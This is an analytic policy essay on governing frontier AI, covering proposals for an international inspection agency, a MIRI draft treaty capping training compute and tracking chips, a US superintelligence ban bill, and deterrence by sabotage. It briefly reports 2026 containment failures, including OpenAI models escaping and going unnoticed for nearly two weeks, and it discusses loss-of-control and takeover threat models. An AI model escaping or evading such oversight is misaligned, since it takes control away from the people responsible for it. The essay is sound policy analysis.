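Critics of the comparison say that states agreed about the nuclear danger but do not agree about AI, that software is not a physical material, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield answers that tests of new models will supply evidence of the danger, which looks more convincing after the containment failures of 2026 than it did in 2024. He also points out that although the finished model is only a file, training it takes enormous amounts of equipment and power. This supports the case for inspecting training, but it would not help inspectors find a stolen copy.

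The IAEA's record is mixed. Belfield, discussing whether it has failed, cites favourable assessments of its work, but before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, and an AI agency would need such powers from the start.

A larger problem with the comparison is that the NPT does not oblige the five nuclear-armed states it recognises to accept inspections. The IAEA could work throughout the Cold War partly because it did not inspect the American and Soviet arsenals. An AI agency on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, and inspect countries that have no frontier models.

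### Calls for an international body in 2026

The UN Secretary-General, the Pope and several academics and companies suggested an IAEA for AI in 2023, but according to Belfield nobody then had a substantial plan. The idea returned in June 2026 with support from the leading developers. On 4 June, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. The company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. According to EM360Tech, its conditions for a pause were that several well-funded developers in several countries take part, that they agree on rules for when it starts and ends, and that someone check compliance.

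Within days, OpenAI also called for an international organisation that could enable coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In early July its chief executive, Sam Altman, named the IAEA, aviation rules and international financial standards as models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which could increase the commercial pressure on them. That risk gives outsiders a reason to want a watchdog, whatever the companies' motives for proposing one.

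On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain thresholds. The call is more cautious than Belfield's plan because the signatories promise only to explore the idea and mention no penalty.

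The text has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined by then, since the call was still open, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI compute, which would leave the signatories with at most a tenth. Inspections agreed among the signatories alone would therefore cover almost no frontier AI.

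### Rival proposals

OpenAI published a different plan on the same day, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It proposes that the United States lead the writing of international standards through the Commerce Department's AI centre and AI safety institutes in other countries. The standards would cover how to measure AI's part in AI research, when people must review automated research, and how to classify and report incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, quotes the company as saying that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law.

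This conflicts with the Nordic call for mandatory testing. It is also much weaker than the organisation OpenAI described in June. The company has not abandoned the idea of a slowdown, and in a separate policy statement it promises to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop". Common measurements would help any future inspectorate, but a country gets very little assurance from a standard that its rivals may ignore.

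China has promoted its own body since July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Li emphasised sharing AI with developing countries, which may attract governments more worried about access than about hidden training runs. If rival organisations form around the United States and China, each may inspect only its own allies.

On 9 November, six countries, including France, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of testing methods and results, but left oversight with national authorities. This fits the stage in Belfield's sequence when countries develop shared standards, before anyone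 monitors compliance or visits a data centre.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, Stanciuc reports. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a more promising place to negotiate than a group limited to willing signatories. In November, Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their initiatives could support each other, according to the Cabinet Office's legally non-binding *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

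### If a major power refuses

Belfield relies on access to chips to persuade countries to join. This should work on most of them, since they have to import advanced chips and would lose more by staying out than by admitting inspectors. It gives other countries no leverage over the United States, whose companies design the leading chips and which would largely decide who received them. It gives them some leverage over China, which an embargo would hurt, but an embargo would also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which no foreign registry would include.

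If either country refused inspection, most of the purpose would be lost, because each mainly wants to know what the other is doing. That shared interest may be the best reason to expect some kind of inspection eventually. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the two governments have already discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents. However, a notice from the other side is much easier to accept than an inspection visit.

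They might also prefer to inspect each other directly. Harack and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles, which became possible partly because the two sides had found new ways to verify missiles. The two countries supplied the inspectors who visited the missile sites. A similar arrangement for AI would leave out the countries that signed the September call but put inspectors where most of the chips are.

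## An agreement to forbid superintelligence and guard the chips

International inspectors could check whether the holder of an AI system was following the rules, but researchers at MIRI, an American non-profit, think nobody knows which rules would make the system safe. In November 2025 four of them, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence yet and that governments should guard the chips needed to build one, possibly for decades. People could keep using most existing AI.

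The argument does not require certainty of disaster. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller has less reason to accept the agreement's drawbacks, which include losing the benefits of better AI and ending the American lead.

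### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will be able to do that, so the draft limits computing power instead. It treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and so as a danger signal like the one in the 1946 plan.

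The times below assume an Nvidia H100 chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, roughly the authors' optimistic rate. This is two and a half times the rate in earlier examples, mainly because it assumes less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

| Limit (FLOP) | Rule | Time for 16 chips to reach it | Time for 64 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | 7 days | 43 hours |
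| 10<sup>23</sup> | Nobody may do more further training than this on a model that predates the agreement | 10 weeks | 18 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Nobody may use more than this to train a new model | 2 years | 6 months |

The top limit is the same as MAGIC's, but no laboratory would be exempt. Officials could allow larger training runs only for purposes they judged safe, such as self-driving cars. The limit is deliberately below the frontier. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it.

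### A council of two

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council on which each had a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, check how their owners used them, decide which research was too dangerous and test new models. Its director-general could change a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

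Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but they would have no vote unless the two governments admitted them to the council. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power over AI lies. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

### Gathering the chips

The agreement would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, if the chips were in one place or had fast connections between them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a declared facility.

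Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than about 100 are difficult to find. The authors' own timetable allows two years to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government would have to find those chips and then convince the United States that it had found them all.

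Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the approval of both the United States and China, because a country might build up a chip industry and then leave the agreement.

### What the owner of 64 chips would have to do

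Take a university with 64 H100s in eight servers:

- 64 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 6.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.
- 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (6.4 × 10<sup>16</sup>) = about 15.6 million seconds, or 181 days.

The university could therefore reach the ban's limit by training one model for six months. Its cluster is four times the size that can go unmonitored, so it would have to declare the chips. It would probably also have to move them to a larger, guarded data centre, because under the proposal clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips should be gathered into a manageable number of places. The university would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Moving them again would require 14 days' notice and official approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

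The university could run existing models, or train a new one for up to 43 hours, without asking permission. For a longer training run, it would have to use only methods on an approved list and let the Technical Body examine all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began.

If the university sold 48 of the chips, it would escape most of these rules. The remaining 16 would take two years to reach the limit, which is one reason the authors chose that number.

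### Watching the chips and the researchers

At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, power readings and repeated samples of work to check what the chips were doing. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training by 2025 methods needs much faster connections than answering users' questions. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites, which a rival would most want to check, could have less intrusive monitoring to make the agreement easier to sign.

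A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But that approval would have to be unanimous, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. The Soviet Union wanted a similar veto in the 1940s. Each country would still have its spies and satellites. A refusal would be alarming, but would not prove that anyone had cheated.

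As with MAGIC, better training methods would gradually make a fixed limit less effective. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as the proposal assumes, then after two years 16 unmonitored chips would need only 80 days to match what a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations can do now. The agreement would therefore ban or supervise research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

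To enforce this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The authors think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Whistleblowers and their families would be able to get asylum.

These are the most intrusive parts of the plan, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse them. They reply that without a ban, a company might build a superintelligence that gave between one and ten people far more power than any inspectorate would have. That is a good reason to prefer the agreement to a race, but it doesn't show that the research rules are necessary. To justify those rules, they rely on the falling cost of training.

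### States outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that had not signed. Even sales of ordinary phone and laptop chips to them would need authorisation. These countries could still rent monitored chips in member states, although the authors suggest members could stop these rentals too.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this. The authors mention a stronger safeguard, in which the two countries would install kill switches in each other's data centres, but leave it out of the draft.

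The agreement would also allow force. Any member could act alone against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if credible evidence showed that the state was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. These "Protective Actions" include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was doing and what would make it stop, limit harm to civilians, and take no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

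### Could enforcement start a war?

The promise not to retaliate would not bind a state that had never signed the agreement, and a member that considered the accusation false might ignore the promise. An attacker would not need permission beforehand. The council would review the strike afterwards, but the United States or China could apparently veto any finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues answer that this danger exists with or without a treaty. A government that believes a rival is about to build something that will kill everyone may attack anyway. MIRI says the agreement is meant to prevent such attacks by offering alternatives, such as inspections and a process for settling disputes. A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues also think being explicit about the use of force would deter cheating.

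This is a reasonable answer if both governments are equally afraid of superintelligence. It is much less convincing if only one is, because that government would see a strike as self-defence and the other would see it as an unprovoked attack. The paper's precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium plant, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would follow a strike on Chinese or American data centres.

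If a country cheated, governments might at least have time to talk first. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in under three hours, but a run a thousand times larger would take it nearly four months. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need. By the proposal's own account, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and their factories, but the proposal keeps the chips because existing AI is useful.

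### Better methods in 2026

Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that better methods could weaken it. At the rate of improvement they assumed, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would now achieve about what 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP did when they published the draft. DeepSeek used that larger amount to train V3, which they described as near the state of the art in August 2025. The limit they set below the frontier would therefore now allow a model about as good as V3. The director-general could lower the limit, so this problem alone would not defeat the agreement.

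Progress has also sped up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The estimate concerns what the models can do, so it doesn't show how quickly the computing limit would have to fall.

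The draft controls training much more tightly than the use of existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if models became able to automate much of AI research, governments would have to control their use as well, which is harder to check. Developers already use their models for this research, so an agreement signed today would have to police what the strongest models were working on or lock them away. Interviews with a few thousand researchers would also reveal less if models were doing much of the work.

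### Political will

In 2025 the authors judged that neither government was worried enough to sign. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. The containment failures of 2026 were near misses, and governments have responded weakly so far. In a September speech at the United Nations, President Trump opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A president with this view is unlikely to give China a veto over American training runs.

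The American and Chinese talks about reporting AI incidents would fit the early stages of MIRI's suggested path to a treaty. That path begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels. Binding limits come only after the two countries have tested ways to verify compliance.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that would ban superintelligence within the United States. They had announced it three weeks earlier, citing the escape of OpenAI's models in July. The company took nearly two weeks to discover the escape, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

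Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence more broadly than MIRI's researchers do. Its definition, which is close to what others call AGI, includes AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get approval before releasing them. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

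| | MIRI draft agreement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds existing systems? | Their present owners, with large chip clusters under monitoring | Their present owners, unless a system is illegal |
| Who can order a stop? | The Technical Body can pause a training run | The new department |
| What prevents theft and escape? | Mainly the ban on building stronger systems | The ban, and supervised removal of dangerous abilities |
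| How can outsiders check? | American and Chinese inspectors | Through any later international agreement |
| What would a rival fear? | A hidden project or a mistaken strike | That Congress might repeal the ban |

The bill would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason objects that this would ban models already in use, since the sponsors say today's models can automate research. The objection seems right about the wording, which is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But it is sensible to worry about this ability, because it also weakens the case for MIRI's focus on training.

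Some people who want regulation also oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause of perhaps several years may be necessary but rejects a permanent ban by one country. The MIRI draft gives him some support, since Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Sanders and Casar would have the government seek a worldwide ban and use export controls, but their domestic pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

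Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill has not become law. Sanders had already tried to restrict the hardware in March with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop new data centres from being built until Congress passed AI safeguards.

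In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it in the next Congress. Such a law would address the main gap in MIRI's draft. But to enforce it, officials would have to monitor continuously how a company was using its models, which they can't do by counting chips.

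## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

MIRI's draft agreement would let governments attack a forbidden AI project under rules they had signed. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would rely on a similar threat without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that each state will refrain from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

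### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and perhaps find a way round other countries' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of good behaviour, and they would also be in danger if the system escaped its makers' control, so they would have strong reasons to stop the project early. A government that expects this should see little point in starting. The paper presents this argument both as a prediction of how states will behave and as a policy for making that behaviour less dangerous.

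Proponents of this kind of deterrence most want to prevent an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defines this as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as opposed to research in which AI assists people. Thousands of AI systems improving AI at machine speed might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

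Rivals would respond in steps, starting with spying and covert interference with training. Open cyberattacks would come next, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. If Chinese intelligence learned that an American company was about to hand all its research over to its models, Beijing could privately ask for an explanation and an inspection. If Washington refused, Chinese agencies could sabotage some of the work, covertly at first and later openly. Each step would give Washington a chance to back down and a better idea of how seriously Beijing took the matter.

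The proposal includes several measures to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would tell one another how their responses would escalate, so that nobody mistook a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would put large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also accept inspections, eventually with help from AI tools, so that rivals could distinguish data centres used in a bid for dominance from those that only serve customers. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals mistook the protection for preparation for such a bid.

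### Compared with nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return, but the two kinds of deterrence work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does a state threaten? | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project, with a risk of wider conflict |
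| When would it act? | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| On what evidence? | Missiles in flight or explosions | A judgement about how close the rival is |
| Can the victim recover? | Hardly | Often, after a delay |
| What has to survive? | Enough weapons to strike back | Each side's ability to damage the other's project |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. For example, sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it, because a developer that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to pay for them. That is true, but it fits badly with the ladder of responses, because the victim of an anonymous attack doesn't know whose demands to meet.

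The evidence would also be much less clear than for a nuclear test. After the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington did not believe that the American monopoly was over. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, which recounts this episode, the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave any comparable trace.

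Recovery may be the most important difference, because a developer whose training run has gone wrong can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft agreement, made this point in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He notes that the Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In war games he had seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never halted it. Those games are weak evidence, since somebody has to guess how well sabotage would work, but they show that a victim may carry on.

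### Seeing what a rival is doing

States can't respond to a project they don't know about. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could follow each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. First, chips and data centres are relatively easy to watch, but better algorithms are harder to detect and may matter more, and DeepSeek's R1 model took Washington by surprise in January 2025. Second, a breakthrough might come too fast for intelligence agencies to understand it. Third, agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some of which work at several sites. Fourth, a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so monitoring may itself raise tensions.

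Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence and attack without cause. If they missed an important new design, they might not get another chance to intervene.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but a government that has prepared to attack first can do more harm by acting on a false report than one that hasn't. The ladder helps because both countries could survive a mistaken attempt to spoil one training run, but it doesn't help when a breakthrough goes unnoticed.

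Arnold's objection is therefore still strong, though less so for China than for the United States. He thinks China has the easier task because American laboratories have weak security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. Published models have also become a poorer guide to what a company has built, now that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly keep far stronger ones for internal use.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

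Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that the threat of sabotage is not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The target country might also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear strike.

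Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development depends on a few enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips, so attackers would not need to hit everything. The data centres are also difficult to put underground because they give off so much heat. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and they would not need to believe in superintelligence to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to missile strikes to change as governments understand the danger, since nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

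In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Conversation (2026), no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime before. Data centres are large and fairly fragile, and they have no air defences of their own. The strikes confirm that they are easy to damage, but are weaker evidence of whether a nuclear power would attack another's. Iran was already at war with the United States, the buildings were in third countries, and nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to stop an AI project.

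Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that appears harmless, but they think either might take that risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. If they are right, the threat of sabotage becomes believable only when there is little time left to carry it out.

Threats of covert sabotage and cyberattacks are credible now because states already carry out both, but such attacks would probably cause only delay. Missile strikes might cause a longer delay, but the threat of them is much less credible. The RAND objection is therefore strong against threats of missile strikes but weak against threats of covert sabotage and cyberattacks.

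Delay could still be worth having. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage:

- The chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence is about 70%.
- If it does, the chance that it attacks effectively enough to cause a six-month delay is about 60%.
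- If it does that too, the chance that the United States backs down is about 60%.
- 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = about 25%.

These are one researcher's guesses. The second step counts only delays that attacks cause, so the total may leave out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat works and nobody attacks.

### Where to draw the line

The RAND researchers also see no obvious threshold for an attack. They expect each side to watch the other with near paranoia, and warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney describe a related problem, "salami slicing", in which a state approaches superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war.

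Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without an exact one. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival that it had crossed a line.

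The power grid is an imperfect comparison for AI research. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and a country at peace has little to gain from causing one, whereas the automation of AI research is gradual, mostly invisible from outside and potentially very profitable. To tell whether research had become fully autonomous, a foreign agency would have to know how much the remaining human researchers still contributed, which even their employer might not know. Strategic ambiguity may make a government more cautious, but other governments would find it very hard to tell when it had crossed this line.

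Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, although the restrictions would also hold back useful AI. He also finds the original plan circular, because the threat of sabotage would give a state leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections the state may not know when to make the threat.

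Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with their own spies and move towards inspections later. This partly answers the circularity, provided the spies are good enough. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that better inspections could let states agree on earlier red lines, a view close to Abecassis's.

### Whether holding back would pay

Critics also argue from game theory that MAIM has no stable equilibrium of restraint because the prize for winning is so large. An equilibrium is a set of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

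A simple calculation shows what they mean. Give a state 0 points for holding back while its rival does the same, and 100 for winning the race. Let *L* be what it loses if sabotage stops it, and *p* the chance that sabotage does so. On average, racing is better than holding back if:

(1 − *p*) × 100 > *p* × *L*

Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the probability that sabotage succeeds is at least 100 ÷ (100 + *L*). The point values below are invented.

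| What the state loses if sabotage stops it | Points lost (*L*) | How often sabotage must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Some wasted money | 1 | 99% |
| A large part of its AI industry | 25 | 80% |
| As much as it hoped to gain | 100 | 50% |

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that the realistic case is close to the top row. A state that gives in loses its project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses about as much, so it may as well go ahead. Rivals could increase the potential loss by threatening targets outside the AI industry, but Abecassis warns that attacking those targets is more likely to cause escalation than attacking the project alone.

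The calculation leaves out the risk that the winner loses control of its system. Suppose that happens one time in three and is worth −100 points to the winner. Winning is then worth 100 × 2/3 − 100 × 1/3, or about 33 points on average. In the middle row, sabotage would have to succeed only 57% of the time instead of 80%. Deterrence therefore works better on leaders who fear losing control of superintelligence than on those who consider only the benefits of winning.

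Some critics go further and treat the prize as infinite, in which case no threat short of certain failure could deter anyone. But governments don't behave as if they would risk everything for one goal, and many are averse to risk. Even if deterrence failed, there could still be an equilibrium in which both countries kept racing and sabotaging each other because neither gained by stopping alone, much as in the war games. That could be quite stable, but it would not be the restraint MAIM is meant to produce.

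Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would still help if a state chose to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would keep racing regardless of the response. Their claim is more modest than the original one and easier to defend. The objection remains serious wherever governments can't verify each other's restraint, because holding back is no longer worth 0 points once a state suspects that its rival is racing in secret.

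### What MAIM implies for custody

Under MAIM, whoever builds an AI system keeps it. Rivals can forcibly stop it through sabotage, which is a crude method, but they have no legal right to shut it down. Each state decides for itself whether to act, whereas the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would put a similar power under voting rules.

A secret, heavily protected project would look the most threatening, because rivals could neither judge its progress nor be sure of stopping it. But visibility alone would not reassure them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm rivals even if satellites could see it, because its purpose would be to win. The same worry applies to Forethought's coalition.

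Today's private developers are closer to what MAIM requires, because they have large data centres in known places and their security is probably not good enough to keep out a determined major power. Delaney concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want developers to reach SL5, the top of RAND's security scale, because rivals need to see into AI projects and be able to disrupt them. Supporters of the race, on Delaney's account, should want hardened data centres, training spread over many sites and a promise of severe retaliation.

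A compromise might be to stop at SL4, which a major power could still defeat with a top-priority effort. But a state that can break in to sabotage a model may also be able to copy it. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article sees some benefit in theft, because it narrows the gap between rivals and so reduces the reason for an attack. But theft also gives another state custody of the model, and that state may guard the weights less carefully.

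*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Measures meant for safety could also make sabotage harder. For example, OpenAI's decision to take frontier training off the internet probably makes it harder for a foreign agency to interfere remotely.

A vulnerable project, however, may invite the attack it is meant to avoid. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that officially naming AI facilities as strategic targets could draw attention to both their value and their weakness. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack, but might also make the decision to attack easier.

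Even a successful strike would destroy computers more reliably than model weights. A custodian with a backup elsewhere could resume work once it had enough chips, so MAIM mainly gives rivals the power to limit a custodian's compute. That power would shrink if dangerous systems came to need fewer chips, or if a country's AI became good enough to block attacks.

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite response to the danger. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the American AI industry to hide, disperse and harden its sites so that a first strike would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the industry more resilient.

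Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, without giving any country sudden control over the rest. If he is right, well-protected projects on both sides could be reassuring, because neither side would have to fear a surprise attack. But if recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within months, the same protection would leave a rival very little time to intervene and no mild way to do so.

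## Whether these arrangements make war between states more or less likely

Supporters of MAIM expect the threat of attack to keep the peace. Others fear that a race to build superintelligence would provoke an actual attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue this in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race.

### Why racing may defeat itself

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would have to include a way round other countries' nuclear weapons. It also assumes that governments understand this and will act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman don't try to prove either assumption. They argue that if both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it succeeded. A cyberattack or a limited missile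 strike could seem less dangerous to them than waiting, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each:

- China might not have realised how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has nobody to beat.
- The United States might keep its project secret. But rivals could watch its data centres, power use, supply chains and researchers.
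- China might expect to win the race itself. But then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

Security that stops spies from stealing the work gives rivals more reason to use force. If spies can steal it, though, rivals will keep up and the United States will gain little by racing.

If the same two beliefs are true, other dangers are greater too. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, it would give a few people enough power to overthrow American democracy.

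This should worry anyone who holds both beliefs, but it doesn't show how likely war is. That depends on whether the advantage would be decisive, whether governments think so, and whether an attack would work.

### Would the advantage be decisive?

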